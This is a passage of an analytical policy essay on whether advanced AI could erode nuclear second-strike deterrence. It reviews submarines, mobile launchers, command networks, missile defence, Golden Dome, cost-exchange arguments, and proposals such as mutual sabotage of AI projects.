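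Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, but also the most uncertain. In principle, an attacker could interfere with warning systems or delay the transmission of orders. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons are not networked and so cannot be hacked directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be.

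A delay in launch orders endangers some weapons more than others. A state could lose its silos during a twenty-minute delay, and a delay of several hours might give an attacker time to hunt its mobile launchers. An undetected submarine can wait for days and then fire, so to stop it the attacker would have to prevent any valid order from ever reaching it.

States use several networks, with different frequencies and software, to make their orders difficult to block. Suppose an order can travel by five routes and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the routes fail independently, the attacker has a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. If one flaw affects them all, the chance could be close to 90 per cent. An AI that found a shared flaw would therefore be much more dangerous than one that found five unrelated flaws. Only the networks' owner can check how much the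 routes have in common.

### Orders for when nobody can give orders

Britain has arranged for its submarines to act even if no message can reach them. Each one carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. An attacker could not prevent this by silencing the British government, and the silence might help convince the captain that the country had been destroyed.

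The letter may also contain an order not to fire. An attacker cannot count on that, since it cannot read the letter in advance or change it over a network. The boat on patrol has about 40 warheads, so even a one-in-four chance that the letter contains an order to retaliate means an average of about ten warheads launched.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if its inputs indicated that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. According to other accounts, officers in a protected bunker would make the final decision. In either case, killing the leaders would not reliably prevent a launch, and a state that feared AI-assisted attacks could build something similar. Goldstein and Salib warn that doing so would increase the risk of accidental war.

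These arrangements limit what any cyberattack can achieve. An attacker may be able to delay an order that a leader has yet to give, but cannot intercept one already in a submarine's safe. Perimeter is less secure in this respect because it depends on sensors and communications that an attacker might also try to disrupt.

### What AI hacking tests can show

Developers and governments test AI's hacking ability on practice networks called ranges, where a model can attack systems without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses ranges that imitate a company's network. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework.

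This is good evidence that AI can seriously damage ordinary networks. It also makes an attack on the contractors and support offices around a nuclear command system more plausible, because they use much of the same commercial software as everyone else.

Success on a cyber range is weak evidence that a model could attack the core of a nuclear command system. Designers usually build a route to the goal into a range, whereas a nuclear network may have no outside connection and may run on old or specially built equipment that appears in no training data. A model can also fail on a range and try again, but a failed attack inside a nuclear command system may set off the response the attacker was trying to prevent.

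The two tasks also have different standards of success. An intruder in a company's network succeeds by reaching one valuable file. To stop retaliation, an attacker has to block every route an order could take at the moment its missiles arrive, and keep those routes blocked. A company would regard an AI breaching nine of its ten layers of protection as a disaster, but an AI that did the same to a nuclear command network might still fail to stop the order.

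No state can safely close this gap with a realistic trial. Winter-Levy points out that testing an attack on a rival's real command network could look like the beginning of a first strike. The attacker has to practise on a copy, which is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Thousands of successful trials would show that the tool works on the copy, but they would not reveal a backup radio that the copy's designers never knew about.

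The attacker would probably also need to keep its access for months or years. During that time, the defender might discover the intrusion or accidentally close the flaw in a routine update. The attacker might not find out until its attack failed. Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws, and nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Even so, a defender's systems may already have a serious flaw that it doesn't know about.

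### Hitting warheads in flight

An attacker can tolerate a few surviving missiles if it can shoot them down. Its missile defence has to detect a launch, track missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them within about half an hour. According to pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors for this, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success.

The table shows the average result if 40 warheads, about as many as one British submarine carries, attack a country with 44 interceptors. It assumes that the defender spreads its interceptors evenly over every object it cannot rule out as a warhead, and that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others.

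| Attack and defence | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| 40 warheads, and the defender recognises every decoy | 17 |
| 40 warheads with 120 decoys that it cannot recognise | 34 |
| The same attack, but interceptors never miss | 29 |
| The same attack, but interceptors never miss and the defender recognises every decoy | 0 |
| 80 warheads, with the same perfect defence | 36 |

AI could help missile defence most by distinguishing warheads from decoys. In space there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead, and the defender has to find a small difference in heat, shape or movement. Software that combines data from several sensors might detect that difference. AI might also predict trajectories better and eventually help engineers design lighter interceptors.

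The last row shows why this may not be enough. Even perfect recognition does not add interceptors, so a large enough attack still saturates the defence. Adding decoys or warheads often costs less than adding interceptors.

Training data is a problem here too, because an AI needs examples of the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide them or mislead observers during missile tests. Decoys are almost as old as long-range missiles. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes how the US Air Force experimented with breaking up a missile's spent fuel tank so that the fragments would confuse the defence. The Air Force first judged the idea impractical but later used it on several missiles.

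Press is more optimistic about defence. He reports that a new American naval radar is 35 times as sensitive as its predecessor. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the new radar can detect targets about 2.4 times as far away (the fourth root of 35) and cover almost six times the area. Longer-range radars give defenders more time to fire one interceptor, see whether it hits, and fire another only if it misses. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, this gives an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead and uses 1.45 interceptors on average, instead of the two used when both are fired at once.

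Press argues persuasively that even an imperfect missile defence could matter if it faced only the missiles left after a disarming strike. Forty-four interceptors would make little difference against 1,000 warheads but could make a large one against five. The retaliating state can still plan for this. *The Standstill Conundrum* notes that Britain and France sized their arsenals to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's numbers.

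### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger American missile shield, now called Golden Dome. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined* describes a layered system, modelled on Israel's Iron Dome, that would cover the continental United States and include sensors and interceptors in space. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because Iron Dome protects small areas from short-range rockets, which are much slower and simpler than intercontinental missiles.

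An interceptor in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites keep moving, so at any moment most interceptors are too far from the launch site. If one in 50 is close enough, the defender must put 50 in orbit for each missile it wants to reach. If a rival adds 20 missiles at one base, the defender must add 1,000 interceptors.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a defence would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and interceptor design. The initial cost would be tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites fall out of orbit, so if each lasted five years, the United States would have to buy the whole constellation four times in 20 years. Stein and colleagues consider the system a poor choice because Russia and China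 could easily develop effective countermeasures.

Winter-Levy gave a far higher figure, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He did not explain how it was calculated. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the earlier one is an initial price for interceptors in space and his covers two decades of a national system. Deaile also thinks Golden Dome might give limited protection against small hostile states.

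Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles underwater. To stop it, a defender would again have to find a quiet object in the sea.

### Comparing them with submarines

| Target | What AI could improve | What AI would not change | What outsiders can check |
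|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Recognising faint sounds | How quickly signals fade in water | Sensor physics and the number of hunters |
| Mobile launchers | Spotting vehicles in images | Missile flight time, and what cover hides | Satellite numbers, roads and some exercises |
| Command networks | Finding flaws in software | Orders already on board a submarine | Very little |
| Missiles in flight | Telling warheads from decoys | The number of interceptors | Interceptor numbers and some test results |

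Mobile launchers are probably the most exposed to AI. A satellite can record a clear image of an uncovered launcher from hundreds of kilometres away, which gives software usable data that it often lacks for submarines. AI also helps most when analysts are short of time, and a launcher's safety depends on how long it goes unseen. The danger is greatest for North Korea. It is smaller but still significant for Russia and China, especially China, which assigns only about 12 per cent of its warheads to submarines. Britain and the United States have no mobile land-based nuclear missiles.

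Missile defence is the least likely of these to surprise rivals. A country cannot hide the launch of thousands of satellites, though it might disguise their purpose, and its rivals can add missiles and decoys while it builds the system.

Command networks are the hardest to assess from open sources. With submarines, an outsider can at least calculate how far sound travels underwater. No physical law sets a similar limit on how many flaws a secret network contains, and fixing one flaw or finding another can make an assessment wrong overnight. The network's operators can inspect it but do not know which flaws a rival has found, and the rival does not know whether those flaws will still be usable if it attacks.

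## Would a large lead in AI remove these obstacles?

Many of the obstacles described so far are partly a matter of money. A navy could follow missile submarines with 100,000 drones if it could afford them, and the United States has only 44 interceptors partly because each one is so expensive. Some writers argue that a state with a large lead in AI could escape such limits by having AI do the research and engineering. Their argument has four premises:

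1. AI automates most research and engineering.
2. Sensors and weapons therefore become far cheaper, or AI discovers kinds that nobody knows how to build today.
3. The leading state puts them into service faster than its rivals can adapt.
4. It can then disarm its rivals, and its leaders trust the new systems enough to act on them.

### Aschenbrenner and Pimpale

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to work like billions of scientists and engineers who never stop. He says it might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks that a lead of a couple of years would probably let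 a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces, including its quietest submarines, and that a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had much better technology and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and at least 20,000 dead. But the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, and that task is much closer to a disarming strike than a tank battle is. He also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress.

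*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest argument that is easier to check and needs no superintelligence, robots or new physics. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that disarming strikes have been unaffordable, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leader could then afford satellites to search for submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his longer blog post on counterforce, discussed earlier, he estimates that this would take two to five years once the leader was far enough ahead.

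### How much research AI can do

The evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI, and suggest that AI may already be starting to speed up its own improvement. Pimpale reports that models in 2026 could complete software tasks that take a person an hour about 80 per cent of the time, on a test that was becoming too easy for the best models. He also mentions discoveries in mathematics and physics. He finds AI much weaker at reasoning about physical objects, but attributes this to a lack of training data, which companies could collect if it became worthwhile.

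Software and mathematics suit AI partly because answers are easy to check. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate that each promising new code-breaking idea from a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars. They say AI can generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. The search may be worthwhile even if nearly all of them fail.

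They put new methods of identifying underwater vehicles in the same class, which seems only partly right. A computer can easily check such a method against old recordings, but a navy may have no recordings of a rival's newest submarine.

It is unclear how much AI is speeding up science as a whole. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report "very few measurements" of the effect and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning that AI could slow science down, because it can make good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories in use.

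None of this evidence directly tests the other three premises. A model that writes excellent software may make some weapons cheaper to design, but its success at software doesn't show what an interceptor will cost, how quickly China will respond, or whether a first strike would work.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's case for the second premise relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A rival that buys 100 more missiles for $100 million forces the defender to spend $1 billion, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

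The example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, but the article forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. The table changes these assumptions and treats decoys as free.

| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
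| $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | 10, because the missile releases nine convincing decoys | $1 million |
| $100,000 | 50, because only one in 50 is in range | $5 million |
| $100,000 | 1,600, for a North Korean missile | $160 million |

The 1,600 comes from the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, according to which the United States would need at least that many interceptors to destroy a single Hwasong-18 reliably. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 space interceptors in Pimpale's plan could stop about 60 such missiles launched together. A modern missile that accelerates faster would require many times more interceptors, according to the essay. Real long-range missiles cost well over $1 million, which helps the defender, but probably not enough to offset a factor of 160.

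Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same because it lacks the leader's AI. That may be roughly true of Russia, but China has its own AI industry. If missiles and interceptors both became ten times cheaper, the cost ratio would still be ten to one against the defence.

### Does cheap design make hardware cheap?

To show how much AI could save, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales make up 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing what they sell, including materials, components and technicians' wages.

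If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. To make the companies' products ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 per cent. For the hundredfold reduction in the missile example, it would have to cut them by about 97 or 98 per cent.

Pimpale reasonably replies that production costs also include a lot of office work. Quality engineers are on the production payroll, and the price of a bought component includes its supplier's research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite where it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings in defence work, where contractors spend heavily on documentation and security clearances.

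But the star tracker is expensive partly because suppliers make so few. A $1 billion design adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor if a company builds 100, but only $10,000 if it builds 100,000. Making design free would therefore save the most per interceptor in small batches, while Pimpale's plan calls for a very large one. AI might still help by finding a design that is easier to manufacture, which seems the more promising route to a cheap interceptor.

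Launches and testing also use fuel, launch pads and hardware. If interceptors last five years in orbit, keeping 100,000 there requires launching about 55 a day. Pimpale recognises in his blog post that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a weapon takes ten years to develop and three of those are spent on physical tests, making everything else 100 times faster still leaves just over three years.

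AI could plausibly make military hardware several times cheaper. At $10 million each, the 100,000 drones would cost $1 trillion, which no navy could pay. At $2 million each, they would cost $200 billion, which a superpower might afford over several years. But each drone would still run out of power in about 12 days, and its signals might reveal its position.

### New discoveries

AI might also change what is physically possible to build. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. Those submarines are supposed to serve until late in the century.

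AI has already produced jumps of this size in a few fields. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the earlier rate of progress, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. However, AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known structures, and no comparable collection of submarine recordings exists.

Faster progress also doesn't extend a sensor's range in proportion. Magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance, so a magnetometer 1,000 times as sensitive as today's would detect a submarine only ten times as far away, at about ten kilometres. A century of progress could produce a sensor that works on some other principle. Aschenbrenner also mentions switching off every enemy nuclear weapon remotely, but he does not say how this would work.

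### Geist on bad data and hard computations

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that any amount of computing will give an attacker a complete picture of its enemy. He argues this in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Geist's first reason is that some data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and the evidence for that theory might be planted too. Geist told the radio station KBIA (2023) that nobody can "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer".

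His second reason comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly problems become harder as they grow. A new report rules out some possible pictures of the battlefield, but the computer has to reconcile it with all the other reports. Geist argues that this work grows faster than the available computing power.

Tracking ships illustrates the problem. Suppose a navy's sensor network reports 20 contacts on each sweep, and the navy wants to know which contacts from different sweeps are the same vessel. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match two sweeps and about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match three. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sweeps without trying every possibility. For three or more sweeps, nobody knows a method that always finds the best match in a reasonable time as the number of contacts grows.

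Lin replies that results like this describe the worst case and practical cases may be much easier, and that computers can often find an answer close to the best one with far less work. Both replies are good for ordinary warfare but weaker for a disarming strike, because a nearly correct map may leave out a submarine and the defender will deliberately try to create hard cases. Even so, the theory does not prove that a future computer couldn't find a few dozen launchers, and Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Planted data seems the more serious of the two problems, since a faster computer doesn't help solve it.

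Geist also expects AI to improve deception. He calls the resulting systems "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as combining faked images and recordings with false radio signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that if Geist is right, AI could help nuclear deterrence survive.

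Pimpale argues that the leader's AI will defeat each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent the next. That could well be true when one program is used to fool another, but the attacker needs to find out what worked in order to improve quickly. Lin points out that defenders know their own forces best and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Simple measures such as netting or faster trucks don't require the defender to have good AI.

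### Advantage against adaptation

Winter-Levy and his co-author, Nikita Lalwani, see the critical question as whether AI progress turns into a usable military advantage faster than threatened states adapt to it. If it does, it opens a window of vulnerability, a period when an attack might succeed. This can happen because AI improves very fast or because a government responds slowly.

A leader needs time to put a new capability into service, and its rival needs time to notice and then respond. The window, in months, is the rival's total time minus the leader's. The numbers below are only illustrative, though 36 months matches the Trump administration's estimate for building Golden Dome, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous.

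| Leader's advantage and rival's response | Months to put into service | Months to notice | Months to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit; rival adds warheads and decoys | 36 | 6 | 24 | None |
| Interceptors in orbit; rival builds new submarines | 36 | 6 | 120 | 90 months |
| Better analysis of existing images; rival hides its launchers | 6 | 24 | 12 | 30 months |

The last row is short for the leader and long for the rival because a state can improve its analysis without its rival seeing any change. The United States may already have pictures of Chinese launchers that no analyst has had time to examine. If new software finds the launchers in those pictures, China sees no new satellites, ships or factories, and may not know that anything has changed. Mass construction is much harder to hide, although Pimpale suggests that a state might disguise nuclear weapons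 in orbit as data centres, in breach of the Outer Space Treaty.

This hidden advantage mainly endangers mobile launchers, since submarines leave so little for sensors to record. A worried state can also take precautions before it notices a breakthrough. If it covers its roads and moves its launchers more often, the window in the last row may never open.

A state that can only respond slowly is in more trouble. Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that building the first Columbia-class submarine will take from 2020 to 2031. They argue that defence planning used to work because science advanced about as slowly as weapons programmes. They would prefer the United States to prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some it develops but never deploys, though they admit this could start an arms race.

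The leader faces delays of its own. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well a force absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb it to a dinner guest whose "jaw is wired shut". Spies may also shorten the lead. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could easily steal the key methods from American laboratories unless the laboratories greatly improve their security. China would still have to build the satellites and factories, but it is good at that.

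Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that the odds remain against the attacker, because it has to overcome every part of the defence at once, while the defender can often respond with old technology. They are less confident about a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They think governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely.

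*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes a fast and prolonged burst of AI progress but still expects China to keep its deterrent, because China could use its own AI to adapt. It is more pessimistic about Russia, which has almost no AI industry, and about the smaller nuclear powers. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give these countries time. This ranking is sensible but incomplete, because a country without advanced AI can still use that time to build decoys and shelters.

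### Would a leader trust the system?

Even a capable AI system is useful for a first strike only if a leader trusts it. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test the claim, and acting on it would risk American cities.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much this doubt matters. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of striking at all, then the gain from success must be at least

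(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. A leader who is 50 per cent sure of success needs a gain of 1,020 to justify attacking. At 90 per cent he needs 122, and at 99 per cent about 20. AI could raise a leader's confidence more than it raises the real odds. If the true chance is 90 per cent but AI leads him to believe it is 99, he may attack for a sixth of the gain that would justify the risk. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which a frightened leader may not believe.

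Winter-Levy cites the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they did not want another war. The United States had few bombs for most of that time, which weakens the example. Pimpale's blog post mentions a second opportunity in the 1950s, when the American arsenal was much larger, and the United States did not attack then either. Both cases are encouraging, but they come from one country and are weak evidence of what another government would do. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make a leader less reluctant to attack.

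The leader might prefer to threaten its rival without attacking. But to make the threat believable, it would have to reveal something about what it can do, and the rival could use that information to end the leader's temporary advantage.

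## How fear of losing the deterrent can cause harm by itself

A state whose missiles are safe can still act as if they were vulnerable, because its leaders must decide years ahead how many warheads to build and how quickly they should be able to fire them, based on what they believe a rival can do.

They have little chance of checking that belief when it concerns AI. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to know when the other has crossed the threshold to superintelligence. Reassuring a rival is also difficult, because a navy has no way to prove that it can't find the rival's submarines. Even if it opened a data centre to inspectors, they would still wonder about the ones they hadn't seen.

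A technology intended for use against one country can also alarm others. The United States would like to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to theirs. This example comes from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), an early statement of the whole problem that draws on three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. The study concludes that a system for tracking an enemy's launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works, presumably because the other side still has weapons and a reason to fire them soon.

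The participants disagreed about whether AI could do the tracking. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent specialist in making AI systems fool one another, thought states would always be able to trick the software. These opinions came from a few dozen invited people before today's AI systems existed, so they are poor evidence of how likely any outcome is. But better AI does not make the point about perception obsolete, because that point depends on how governments behave.

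In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, and governments that fear each other don't usually become more open.

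### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

Goldstein and Salib apply the problem to the race between the United States and China to build AGI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not "rule the world", because a nuclear-armed loser can still refuse demands that threaten its survival. The winner might fight and win more proxy wars. If the United States lost, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still protect its own territory.

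Some argue that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, the race to build it is dangerous whoever wins. States will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, and if they fail, deterrence will no longer give anyone a reason to keep the peace.

This is a good argument against expecting to win the race and be safe. It is less convincing as an argument that the winner's identity hardly matters, since a government that expects someone to gain that much power will want very badly to keep its rival from getting it. Leaders also won't know which of the two possibilities is true. They could take the desperate measures suited to the second when the first is true, and accept all the extra risk to guard against a capability that nobody has.

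### What a frightened state might do

The most obvious response is to build more weapons. Suppose a government wants 100 warheads to survive an attack. It needs 200 if it thinks the attacker would destroy half its arsenal, 1,000 if it expects to lose 90 per cent, and 10,000 if it expects to lose 99 per cent. A slightly more pessimistic guess about a rival's AI can therefore justify building thousands more warheads, and the rival cannot be sure that they are only for retaliation.

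Russia's Sarmat missile may be an example. Russia once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles with multiple warheads and rely more on mobile ones. According to Geist and Lohn, worry that the United States could find the mobile launchers seems to have helped change its mind. Silos are easy to find, though, so Russia would probably have to fire a Sarmat while an attack was under way. (It also planned a defence system that would make incoming warheads explode slightly too far from the silo.)

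Launch on warning gives a leader minutes to judge whether an alarm is real, and fear affects that judgement. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. If the leader thinks the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis and reports of the rival's AI lead him to put the chance at one in 1,000, the same alarm looks 91 per cent likely to be real, even though the sensors are no more accurate.

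Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers the historical evidence strong that wars start because somebody decides to fight, not by accident. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary wars, in which leaders usually have days or weeks to think, but less so about nuclear war, because a leader who launches in response to a false alarm has also made a decision.

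A government might also worry that an enemy will kill its leader before he can order a nuclear launch. In the United States, only the president can give that order, as far as the public knows. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of assassination by AI-guided drones could let more people give it. But each of them might misread a situation or go rogue. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance per year of ordering a wrongful launch, the risk over 30 years would be about 0.3 per cent with one person and about 6 per cent with 20.

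Goldstein and Salib also describe an automatic retaliation system that launches unless someone cancels it with a coded message at regular intervals. A broken communications link normally prevents a launch, but in this system it could cause one. If a message is due every day and one in a million fails to arrive, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 years is about 1 per cent. They also imagine a weaker state threatening to blow up a hidden nuclear stockpile where it is stored, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would deter an attacker whose missile defences had become too good.

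Geist and Lohn distinguish first-strike stability, when no one can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation, from crisis stability, when a confrontation can be kept from escalating. Overwhelming automatic retaliation strengthens first-strike stability but badly weakens crisis stability, because both sides move forces to send signals during a crisis, and a machine may mistake a signal for an attack.

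James Fearon mentions that a state could also respond to better missile defences by smuggling small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance. The state would have to trust agents abroad with these weapons, and if the rival found one, it might well conclude that an attack had begun.

Finally, the frightened state could attack the rival's AI programme. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines and the researchers themselves. A state that is falling behind might feel it must attack now or never, and one that is ahead might attack to keep its lead. Either attack could start an unnecessary war. Neither is inevitable, and Mueller thinks China may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. In that case, China would rather steal from American laboratories than destroy them.

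### Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this last danger into a source of stability, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this proposal, states would hold back from aggressive bids for sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage their projects.

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while this sabotage would come before the rival had finished building anything. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on steps of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss what would trigger each one, and eventually inspect one another's data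 centres. They mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved.

Sabotage is at least feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI projects need huge data centres, which give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They also say that most AI laboratories have remarkably poor security.

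Critics doubt that the threat would make anyone stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state which halts its AI programme loses the programme, and so does a state whose programme is sabotaged. Let V be the value of finishing, q the chance that rivals wreck the project, and K any further penalty they impose. Stopping is worth nothing, and carrying on is worth

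(1 − q)V − qK.

If K is zero, carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Including the cost of the project, which the formula leaves out, would make stopping more attractive. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of success, a penalty of only about a ninth of V is enough to make stopping the better choice. At 50 per cent, the penalty has to be as large as V. So the objection is right about sabotage that only ends the project. Threatening something worse could work, but the worse the threatened action is, the more the threat resembles a threat of war.

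Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to carry on, because it would push that state towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protecting its data centres. If the state refused all negotiation, its rivals would at least know its intentions. That seems fair, though a state might also protect its data centres simply because others had threatened to attack them.

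The threat also depends on knowing what a rival is doing, as Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any AI race, with or without their proposal. They are right, but a policy of sabotage makes a wrong guess more dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival may bomb a data centre instead of just wasting money. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to improve visibility eventually, and argue that states will accept inspections only under pressure.

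David Abecassis worries that AI research could accelerate within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. They also don't think deterrence needs a precise red line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. That example is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is obvious, while a laboratory that has quietly handed its research over to AI may look much the same from outside.

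Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney criticize the proposal more broadly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, because China and the United States are probably only months apart. Fearon's objection to panic also counts against the proposal, since a rival has much less reason to attack an AGI project if AGI can't free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that no government can base its security on the hope that it won't.

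Hendrycks and Khoja's description of the danger is more convincing than their remedy. States probably will be tempted to sabotage a project that they believe threatens their survival, but it is much less clear that announcing the threat of sabotage makes war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Other researchers would rather reduce the fear than use it. For example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favour making societies and AI industries harder to knock out.

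### The missile gap, psychic spies and the hafnium bomb

Governments have been afraid of technological surprise before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the new Corona spy satellites to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for such missiles, which meant that the United States was ahead.

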